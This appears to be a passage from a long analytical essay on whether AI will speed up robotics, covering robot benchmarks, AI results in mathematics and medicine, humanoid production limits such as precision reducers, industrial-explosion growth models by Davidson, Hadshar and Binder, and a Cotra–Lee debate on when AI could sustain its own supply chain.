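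A race is a poor test of a robot worker. The track is flat and the robot knows where to go, so running resembles the navigation tasks that robots were already good at, and the robot doesn't have to handle any objects. A better time can come from stronger motors, better training in simulation or simply more teams entering, and nobody can tell which from the result alone. Such records also tend to fall fastest when a contest is new. Another cut of the same proportion would bring the time below four seconds, an average of over 90 km/h, so times can't keep falling at the past year's rate.

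The Olympic tasks are closer to useful work, but the robots are still unreliable at them. Physical Intelligence's robots succeeded about 52% of the time on average, according to Rivière and Denain, so somebody would have to watch every attempt and redo almost half. To match a warehouse robot that succeeds 99% of the time, they would have to fail about 48 times less often, and a good demonstration video doesn't show whether that would take one year or ten. The company also chose which skills to train after seeing the list of tasks. Holson says the method is to have a person operate the robot through each task hundreds of times, and Physical Intelligence says most of the tasks took less than nine hours of new recordings.

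Nine hours is impressively little and may be the best sign of progress here, but we would need the same measurement for later tasks of similar difficulty to show a trend. Physical Intelligence's result also has no known connection to automated research. People at the company developed its methods, and much of their work was of a kind that robotics teams did before AI agents could help.

### Is there any long-run measure of robot ability?

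Robotics doesn't seem to have a standard benchmark for measuring progress. Testing a robot takes hardware and someone to put the objects back after each attempt, and two laboratories rarely have the same arm, table or lighting. *How do We Quantify Progress in Robotics?* recommends a tournament instead, in which policies are compared in pairs and rated on the results, much as chess players are. In RoboArena, which works this way, a laboratory submits a policy and volunteers elsewhere compare it with a rival's.

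A tournament needs fewer tests than a full set of benchmarks, but its ratings are only relative. On the usual chess scale, a lead of 400 points means an expected score of about ten out of eleven, whether both players are beginners or masters. New policies might therefore gain 100 points a year while the rate of dropped cups barely changed. Keeping old policies in the pool for years would help, provided that the robots and tasks stayed the same. Teams could also cheat. According to *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?*, some teams volunteered to judge policies in RoboArena and then often left the assigned comparisons unfinished. If a team abandoned comparisons that its own policy was losing, that policy's rating would be too high.

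Companies that run robots have many years of figures on parcels sorted per hour or stoppages per week. These are real measures of progress, but each covers one job, and they can improve because of a better conveyor belt or softer packaging rather than better robots. They also leave out anything the robots can't yet do well enough to sell.

### Mathematics and medicine

In fields where results are easy to check, AI's effect in 2026 has been clear without any index. In September, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, showing that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. Live Science reported that about 10,000 AI agents had found it in 88 hours. A computer has checked the proof. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster disputes who deserves the credit. In December, Anthropic posted a proof by Claude that settles the invariant subspace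 problem, a question about infinite-dimensional spaces that had been open for decades.

Many able people failed to solve these problems over those decades, so it is hard to believe that the problems would all have been solved in the same few months without AI. The agents also produced the proofs themselves. Together, these facts come close to strong evidence that AI has sped up progress, at least on problems that somebody has already stated precisely.

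Drug development is at the other extreme. In September 2026 Insilico Medicine dosed the first patient in what it calls the first Phase 3 trial of a drug from generative AI. The drug, rentosertib, treats lung scarring. Phase 3 is the large trial that normally precedes approval, and the trial's lead investigator expects approval to take another three to four years if things go well. Better AI can propose molecules faster and perhaps choose ones that are more likely to work, but doctors still have to wait to see how patients' lungs respond.

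Parts of robotics resemble each of these fields. A simulator can score a grasp in seconds, almost as a proof checker scores a proof, and the agents in SEAR and *LLMs as MDP Designers* could make thousands of attempts. A grasp on a physical table takes about a minute. Testing whether a robot hand lasts for a year is much like a drug trial. If the comparison holds, robotics should speed up first on simulated benchmarks, then on short physical tasks, and only much later in the durability of hands and motors.

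Progress so far fits that order. Scores for general models directing a simulated humanoid rose by 20 to 28 points in a single round of releases, while RoboBuilder's agents needed people to build every robot. The comparison with medicine is too pessimistic in one respect, because a robot that drops a cup harms nobody and a company can run a hundred robots at once without asking a regulator. Mathematics is too hopeful a comparison, since a robot has to work in each new kitchen, while a proof is finished once it is correct.

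### The four premises so far

| Premise | Strength of the evidence | Which way it points |
|---|---|---|
| AI takes over most of the work of AI research | Strong for coding and engineering, weak for whole projects | For partial automation. Against full automation with the models tested in 2026 |
| General-purpose AI then improves faster | Strong that benchmark scores sped up, weak that AI caused it | For |
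| Better general-purpose AI makes robots better | Strong for control in simulation, weak for robotics research | For |
| Data, physical tests and robot bodies don't cancel the gain | Nearly absent | Unclear |

The second premise is rated "weak" for its cause because the best evidence comes from one company and most of it is secret. A measurement would be most useful for the fourth premise, since nobody has timed a whole robotics programme with and without agents. Michael's remark that coding agents have not yet dramatically sped up robotics is an informed impression, not a measurement.

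Output per hour in American businesses outside farming grew 2.1% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics. That growth rate is at the low end of its range over the past two years, so it shows no acceleration in the economy as a whole. But it is almost no guide to robotics research, which employs few people and whose results take years to reach customers. Nobody has measured the rate of progress in robotics itself, so the absence of a visible acceleration there is not evidence that none has happened.

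A usable measurement of whether robotics is speeding up would take little robot time. Suppose an institute tested each year's best policy on the same 20 tasks with the same type of arm, making 50 attempts at each task, or 1,000 in all. Near a success rate of 50%, chance alone would give each year's result a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, and the difference between one year's gain and the next an error of about 3.9 points. If the yearly gain doubled from 5 points to 10, the institute could not be confident that it had sped up. With 4,000 attempts a year, the error on that difference would fall to about 1.9 points, small enough to detect the doubling. At two minutes an attempt, this would take one arm 133 hours a year. It would be harder to keep the objects, lighting and arms the same for three years. It would also be harder to find roboticists willing to work without AI for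 comparison during those years, if they are as reluctant as METR's programmers were.

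## Robots that build robots, and how fast production could grow

A company can send a finished robot policy to every machine it has sold in an afternoon, but it has to build each new robot from motors, gears and metal. A better hand design is no use until a factory makes the hand, and a laboratory needs many robots to run many endurance tests at once. The number of robots therefore limits both how much work they do and how quickly people or AI can improve them.

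More robots could speed up robotics, because robots can help build more robots and each new one can run tests and record data. The research equation for robots leaves out both loops because it treats effort as coming from outside. Both are weak so far. Makers shipped more than 22,000 humanoids in the first half of 2026, over 60% of them for entertainment, performance, research or data production, according to Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Shipments Soar Nearly 300 Percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026). Only 13% were for manufacturing. Tesla and Figure plan to use robots on new production lines, according to Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Installations Reach 16,000 Units in 2025*.

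### The three stages of an industrial explosion

In a May 2025 research note for Forethought, Davidson and Hadshar consider what would happen if the first loop became strong. They call the result an industrial explosion and expect it to begin before robots work well.

In the first stage, people still do the physical work but AI directs them. An AI watches and listens through workers' phones and gives them advice, while other AI systems reorganise whole factories. Davidson and Hadshar guess that this could raise physical output about tenfold. Average workers would become about twice as productive, better organisation would triple firms' productivity, and office workers displaced by AI would double the manual workforce.

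Tenfold is probably too high. Damon Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion — Part 3* (2026) examines the same gap between good and average producers, and finds that a factory more productive than 90% of its industry makes only about 50% more than an average one from the same inputs. Binder attributes about a third of the spread between factories to things AI could fix, such as management. Twice as many workers would also need more machines.

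In the second stage, robots and other machines do all the physical work, including making more robots. Factories would make parts and machines for one another until the network as a whole could reproduce itself, though no single robot would copy itself. Many of the first robots might be humanoids, because existing equipment suits human bodies, but Davidson and Hadshar expect other shapes to prove more efficient later.

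The third stage is nanotechnology, in which very small machines build things. Small things can copy themselves faster than large ones. Some bacteria double in hours, fruit flies in days and rats in about six weeks, so Davidson and Hadshar take days or weeks as the shortest time in which a robot population could ever double. These organisms show that physics allows such speeds, but nobody knows how to build a machine that multiplies as fast and can also make a car, so this stage is far more speculative than the others.

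Davidson and Hadshar expect all this to start later than the acceleration in AI software, because AI research covers a narrower range of tasks than physical work, happens entirely on computers, and leaves plenty of records for AI to learn from. They also expect it to run more slowly. AI algorithms double in efficiency in a year or less, while Davidson and Hadshar guess that robot technology takes one to four years. Making millions of robots would take years even with a perfect humanoid design, whereas a company that has trained a powerful AI can run millions of copies at once.

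### How long the first doubling would take

The last doubling of the world's robots took six years. Davidson and Hadshar use two methods to estimate how much faster the number could double with today's physical technology and unlimited AI thinking.

One way to estimate how fast production could grow is to ask how quickly factories could reproduce themselves. American manufacturers produce about $2.60 of value a year for every $5.40 of buildings and machines they own. If all that value took the form of new buildings and machines, the stock would double in about two years. AI might make that two to four times faster by directing the work better.

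One way to estimate how fast robot production could grow is to ask how soon a humanoid would pay for itself. A manual worker in the United States earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked day and night at twice the average pace would do the work of six people, worth $240,000 a year, so a $100,000 robot would pay for itself in five months. Five months is too optimistic as a doubling time, because the price of a robot today covers only a small share of the cost of a factory that will last for years. Doubling the number of robots in five months would mean building new factories in weeks. Davidson and Hadshar therefore lengthen the estimate to between one and two years, then shorten it to a year or less because AI would replace the engineers and managers whose salaries are part of a robot's cost.

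The main text puts the first doubling at about a year, but the appendix ends with "a few years". The difference is large over a soft takeoff. After five years, there would be 32 times as many robots if their number doubled every year, but only about three times as many if it doubled every three years.

### Learning curves

Robots that always took a year to double would grow fast but at a constant rate. For growth itself to speed up, robots have to become easier to make. Davidson and Hadshar estimate when that would happen from learning curves, or Wright's law, the observation that a product's cost tends to fall by a steady share each time the total number ever made doubles. If it takes $n$ doublings to halve the cost, then the cost of the $Q$-th unit is

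$$C(Q)=C(1)\,Q^{-1/n}$$

With $n=3$, each doubling cuts the cost by about 21%. Robots that take half the labour, materials and machine time to make can be produced twice as fast, so halving the cost doubles the growth rate.

Davidson and Hadshar found no trustworthy estimate of $n$ for robots. ARK Invest, an investment firm, gives $n=1$ but doesn't publish its raw data. Studies of other products give 1 to 10 for chemicals, 1 to 2.5 for hardware and 2 to 10 for energy. The value is 3 for the whole economy and 0.2 for Moore's law, the steady growth in the number of transistors on a chip. These last two are roughly $1/r$, where $r$ is the returns to research. For robots, Davidson and Hadshar settle on 1 to 5.

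The table applies that range to robots whose first doubling takes a year, if each later doubling is shorter by the same share.

| Doublings needed to halve the cost | Fall in cost per doubling | Time until growth is twice as fast | Robots by then, compared with the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 1 year | 2 times |
| 3 | 21% | 2.4 years | 8 times |
| 5 | 13% | 3.9 years | 32 times |

In all three cases, growth speeds up within a five-year takeoff only if the first doubling begins near the start. Davidson and Hadshar also warn that factories, machine tools and power plants have their own learning curves, and the slowest could hold back the rest. It is also hard to know how much of the past fall in costs came from making more of a product and how much came from research done at the same time.

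### Half a million humanoids a year

Robot production starts from a low base. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), a study for Epoch AI, estimated how many robots of each kind factories made in 2025 and how fast output was growing.

| Type of robot | Made in 2025 | Time for yearly output to double |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Four-legged robots | 81,000 | 10 months |
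| Robot arms | 570,000 | 8 years |
| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 3.5 years |

The humanoid trend is the fastest and the least reliable. Going from a few hundred robots to a few thousand is much easier than going from 500,000 to a million. Also, most buyers in 2025 wanted humanoids for research or marketing, since the robots could do little useful work.

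Growth in 2026 has been a little slower than the trend. Vedomosti's *Мировые поставки гуманоидных роботов превысили 38 000 экземпляров* (2026) reports Counterpoint's count of more than 16,000 humanoids shipped in the third quarter and 38,000 in the first nine months. Shipments averaged about 11,000 a quarter in the first half, so they have been doubling roughly every eight months.

The part most likely to run short is the precision reducer, a set of gears that turns a motor's fast, weak spin into slow, strong movement at a joint. A humanoid has 20 to 40 reducers, including about six of the planetary type, which are used in the thighs and other weight-bearing joints. The world makes about 3 million planetary reducers a year, enough for 500,000 humanoids if no one else bought any. The supply of another type, common in elbows, would limit production to the same number.

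Five doublings would take output from 16,000 a year to 512,000. If each takes six months, humanoid makers would hit the limit in two and a half years, around the start of 2028. Output would still be small compared with the workforce. Denain and Rivière estimate that billions of people do physical work. If the number is two billion, 500,000 robots is one for every 4,000 workers. Even if each robot worked three shifts as well as a person, a year's production would replace less than 0.1% of those workers. Reaching a billion robots a year would take eleven more doublings.

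The same half-million robots would make a far bigger difference to research. If each recorded 2,000 hours of work a year, together they would produce a billion hours annually, more than the 876 million that Goldberg calculated as the equivalent of a large vision-language model's training data. Most of the recordings would be of jobs the robots had already mastered, but they could still ease the data shortage long before there were enough robots to measurably affect employment figures.

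Denain and Rivière expect the limit on reducer output to rise. Making reducers requires micrometre accuracy, rather than the nanometre accuracy of chipmaking, and doesn't require clean rooms. Current expansion plans are consistent with output doubling by 2028 and quadrupling by 2030. However, a robot with very dexterous hands might need three times as many reducers, so improving robots and building more of them would compete for the same parts.

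They also suppose that robots suddenly become able to do most manual work at the end of 2027, and that buyers want as many as they can get. By the end of 2030, they think factories could clearly make 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year and plausibly 5 to 10 million, while more than 15 million would take unusual luck. They base these estimates partly on past industrial expansions. When war suddenly raised demand for fighter planes, annual growth in American output rose from 1.25-fold to 2.8-fold, but building a synthetic rubber industry from almost nothing still took the country four years.

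The other reason is the time it takes to build factories. A new plant takes at least six to nine months in China, where nearly all humanoids are already made (TechNode, *Chinese Makers Accounted for More Than 97% of Global Humanoid Robot Shipments*, 2026), and usually more than two years in the West. Making ten million humanoids a year would take about 20 factories the size of Tesla's in Texas, with 40,000 people to build them and 40,000 to 120,000 to run them. These numbers are small for the world's car industry, so factories would not be short of workers at first, and robots that could assemble robots would not speed up production much. Denain and Rivière leave robots building robots out of their forecast for a similar reason, since it would matter only once a great many capable robots were at work.

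Ordinary factory robots show no sign of explosive growth yet. The International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026) reports that the number in use has more than doubled in seven years. The federation forecasts that annual installations will grow about 7% a year, from 655,000 in 2026 to 806,000 in 2029.

### An economy that needs no workers

Denain and Rivière ask how fast people could make robots. Binder asks how fast the economy could grow once robots and AI did all the labour, about a third of which needs movement and dexterity in a self-building economy, according to Binder's breakdown of physical work. Hanson's earlier *The Labor-From-Factories Explosion*, on Overcoming Bias, explains why growth could be dramatic. Factories can double their equipment in weeks or months, but the number of workers grows slowly, and extra machines are useless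 without workers. Machines that replaced the workers would remove this limit.

Binder's main calculation, in *The AI Industrial Explosion — Part 1* (2026), uses the US government's input-output tables. Each column lists the inputs needed to make a dollar's worth of a product, such as the ore, coal and electricity needed to make steel. Companion tables list the equipment and buildings each industry needs, such as a steelmaker's furnaces, and how fast they wear out. Wassily Leontief, who devised the method, used it in 1945 to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and his projection was accurate to within a couple of per cent.

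In an economy with only one product, the sum is short. Suppose each dollar of yearly output uses up $a$ dollars of materials and $d$ dollars of wear, and requires $b$ dollars of equipment. If nobody consumes anything, whatever is left over becomes new equipment, and the economy grows at the rate

$$g=\frac{1-a-d}{b}$$

With $a=0.5$, $d=0.1$ and $b=0.7$, growth is 57% a year, compounded continuously, and output doubles in 1.2 years. Binder does this calculation for 398 industries at once and finds the fastest rate at which all of them can grow together, which the mathematician John von Neumann showed how to compute. Binder keeps today's production methods but replaces each worker with a $30,000 humanoid, computing power, or both. The table shows output's doubling time as he adds complications one by one.

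| Added assumption | Plants run as they do now | Plants run day and night |
|---|---|---|
| Robots and AI work for free | 1.1 years | 0.8 years |
| Robots and computing cost money | 1.2 years | 0.9 years |
| Ores get poorer and other energy replaces fossil fuels | 1.4 years | 1.0 years |
| Equipment and buildings take time to install | 1.5 years | 1.2 years |
| People consume part of the output | 3.0 years | 2.2 years |

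"Doubling every year" describes an economy that reinvests everything. Binder thinks competition would push countries close to that, because a country that reinvested half its output would fall within about two years to half the size of a rival that reinvested everything.

In his essay for a general audience, Binder writes that a tenfold rise in the cost of robots and chips would not change the growth rate significantly. But in his own calculation, it lengthens the doubling time from 1.2 years to 2.1 if plants are run as they are now. Growth would still be very fast, but only just over half as fast as without the cost increase.

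Some of his other assumptions are cautious. For example, he allows no new technology in Part 1. In Part 3 he lets industries choose methods that suit cheap labour, such as doing without offices, building machines that wear out sooner, or making steel as a 1947 mill did, with many workers and little machinery. Output then doubles every four to eight months, though he is unsure of several of the adjustments.

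The United States would need time to reach the fastest possible growth because it makes a lot of services and consumer goods but few machine tools. Machinery is about 1% of its output and would be 17% in an economy built to grow as fast as possible. In *The AI Industrial Explosion — Part 2*, Binder calculates the quickest way to make this shift without letting living standards fall. He measures growth by energy production because everything needs energy. If half of output is reinvested and new plant takes six months to come into use, energy production doubles in 4.3 years and again 2.3 years later. The number of robots passes 20 million in about the fourth year. A five-year soft takeoff would be nearly over before the economy had doubled once, even if every robot worked perfectly from the first day.

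### Objections to Binder's estimate

Readers of *The AI Industrial Explosion — Part 1* on LessWrong asked whether advanced chips would be a bottleneck. Binder replied that chips are a small part of the equipment the economy needs and that spending could make up for long delivery times, but he admitted that a bottleneck could be hidden within one of his larger industries. Reducers, a type of gear used in robots, could be one. They would be a tiny part of machinery in the tables, so an average over all machinery wouldn't show that a robot maker was waiting for them.

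Another reader wondered who would buy so many goods. Binder's essay has a partial answer: giving everyone the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output, or more than three doublings. Growth beyond that would depend on governments or companies wanting to build for other reasons, such as an arms race.

Economists more often object that some jobs will resist automation. Jones and Tonetti model an economy in which every task is essential, so total production stays finite even if the output of some tasks is infinite. This applies the bottleneck formula to a whole country. Binder accepts this but disputes how soon it would matter. If people still had to do one task in twenty, the workers freed from the other nineteen could move to it, and output could grow twentyfold before labour ran short again.

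*Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) includes regulation among nine arguments against explosive growth. Binder thinks regulation would delay such growth, since a country that banned robots would soon fall behind its neighbours. Oil would run short after the economy had grown severalfold, and he estimates that switching to electricity would lengthen the doubling time to nearly two years.

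The most useful criticism for anyone interested in dates comes from Vasco Grilo's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), which remarks that Binder's analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but "say very little about its likelihood". Binder starts from AI that can do any remote job and infers that it could also operate robots. The evidence on touch, data and testing bears on whether and when robots will get that good, but input-output tables can't help answer that question.

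### Could AI keep itself going without people?

In their conversation, Cotra and Lee debated a much harder milestone, a self-sufficient AI population. Cotra defines this as one that could keep growing after every human had died, so it would have to run the mines, chip factories and power plants as well as the robots. She thinks this is more likely than not within ten years. Lee gives it less than a 10% chance within 20 years, with a median estimate of 50 years and a 10% or 20% chance that it never happens.

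They disagree less about production than those numbers suggest. Lee accepts that once a good robot is in mass production, a learning curve makes its cost and the number built quite predictable. He guesses it would take 10 to 20 years to go from a working prototype to between 100 million and a billion robots. In Binder's fastest version, the total reaches hundreds of millions by the eighth year.

Lee worries more about repairs. A million robots that build a million robots a year will double in number in a year if none of them break. If each lasts only a year, the new ones just replace the old ones. Binder's tables include wear at the rates of today's machinery, which would be too low for a humanoid whose elbow motor fails after a week.

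He also thinks the last few per cent of the work will need people for a long time. Simple robots already do most of the work in many jobs, and it is cheaper to hire someone to put a box of parts within a simple robot's reach than to buy a robot that can walk. The remaining tasks are also spread across many places, so if a mine in Chile needs a person for 1% of the work, someone has to be at that mine. This weakens Binder's twentyfold figure, which relies on workers moving to wherever the remaining tasks are and knowing how to do them.

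Lee's other argument is about practical know-how. He thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished and left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, because much of what the workers knew was never written down, such as which settings stop a particular machine in Taiwan from going wrong. Similar knowledge is spread throughout the economy.

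Cotra gives two answers. First, companies would find it profitable to train AI on this knowledge, since chip factories can't keep up with demand. Second, AI might by then be good enough to read the textbooks, do the job badly at first and work out the rest. The first answer is stronger for chips than for the thousands of dull parts that chip factories depend on, because nobody would pay for the training on those. The second requires AI to learn quickly from mistakes on expensive equipment. In ENPIRE and SEAR, agents learned from physical trial and error, but on tabletop tasks where a failed attempt took a minute.

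Lee's argument is a stronger objection to production without people than to faster growth with people still involved. He expects robots to take over 95% to 99% of many jobs, with people doing the rest and the whole system expanding. Robot factories could multiply that way for years without ever becoming self-sufficient.

Lee said that a rapid rise in the number of humanoids, even mediocre ones, would be a sign that he was wrong. Shipments nearly quadrupled in the year to the first half of 2026, but Vedomosti reports that most humanoids in factories and warehouses were still there as experiments. Cotra would rather count the people AI depends on, who she guesses number in the tens of millions today. She wants someone to map the whole supply chain from mine to data centre and track how fast that number falls.
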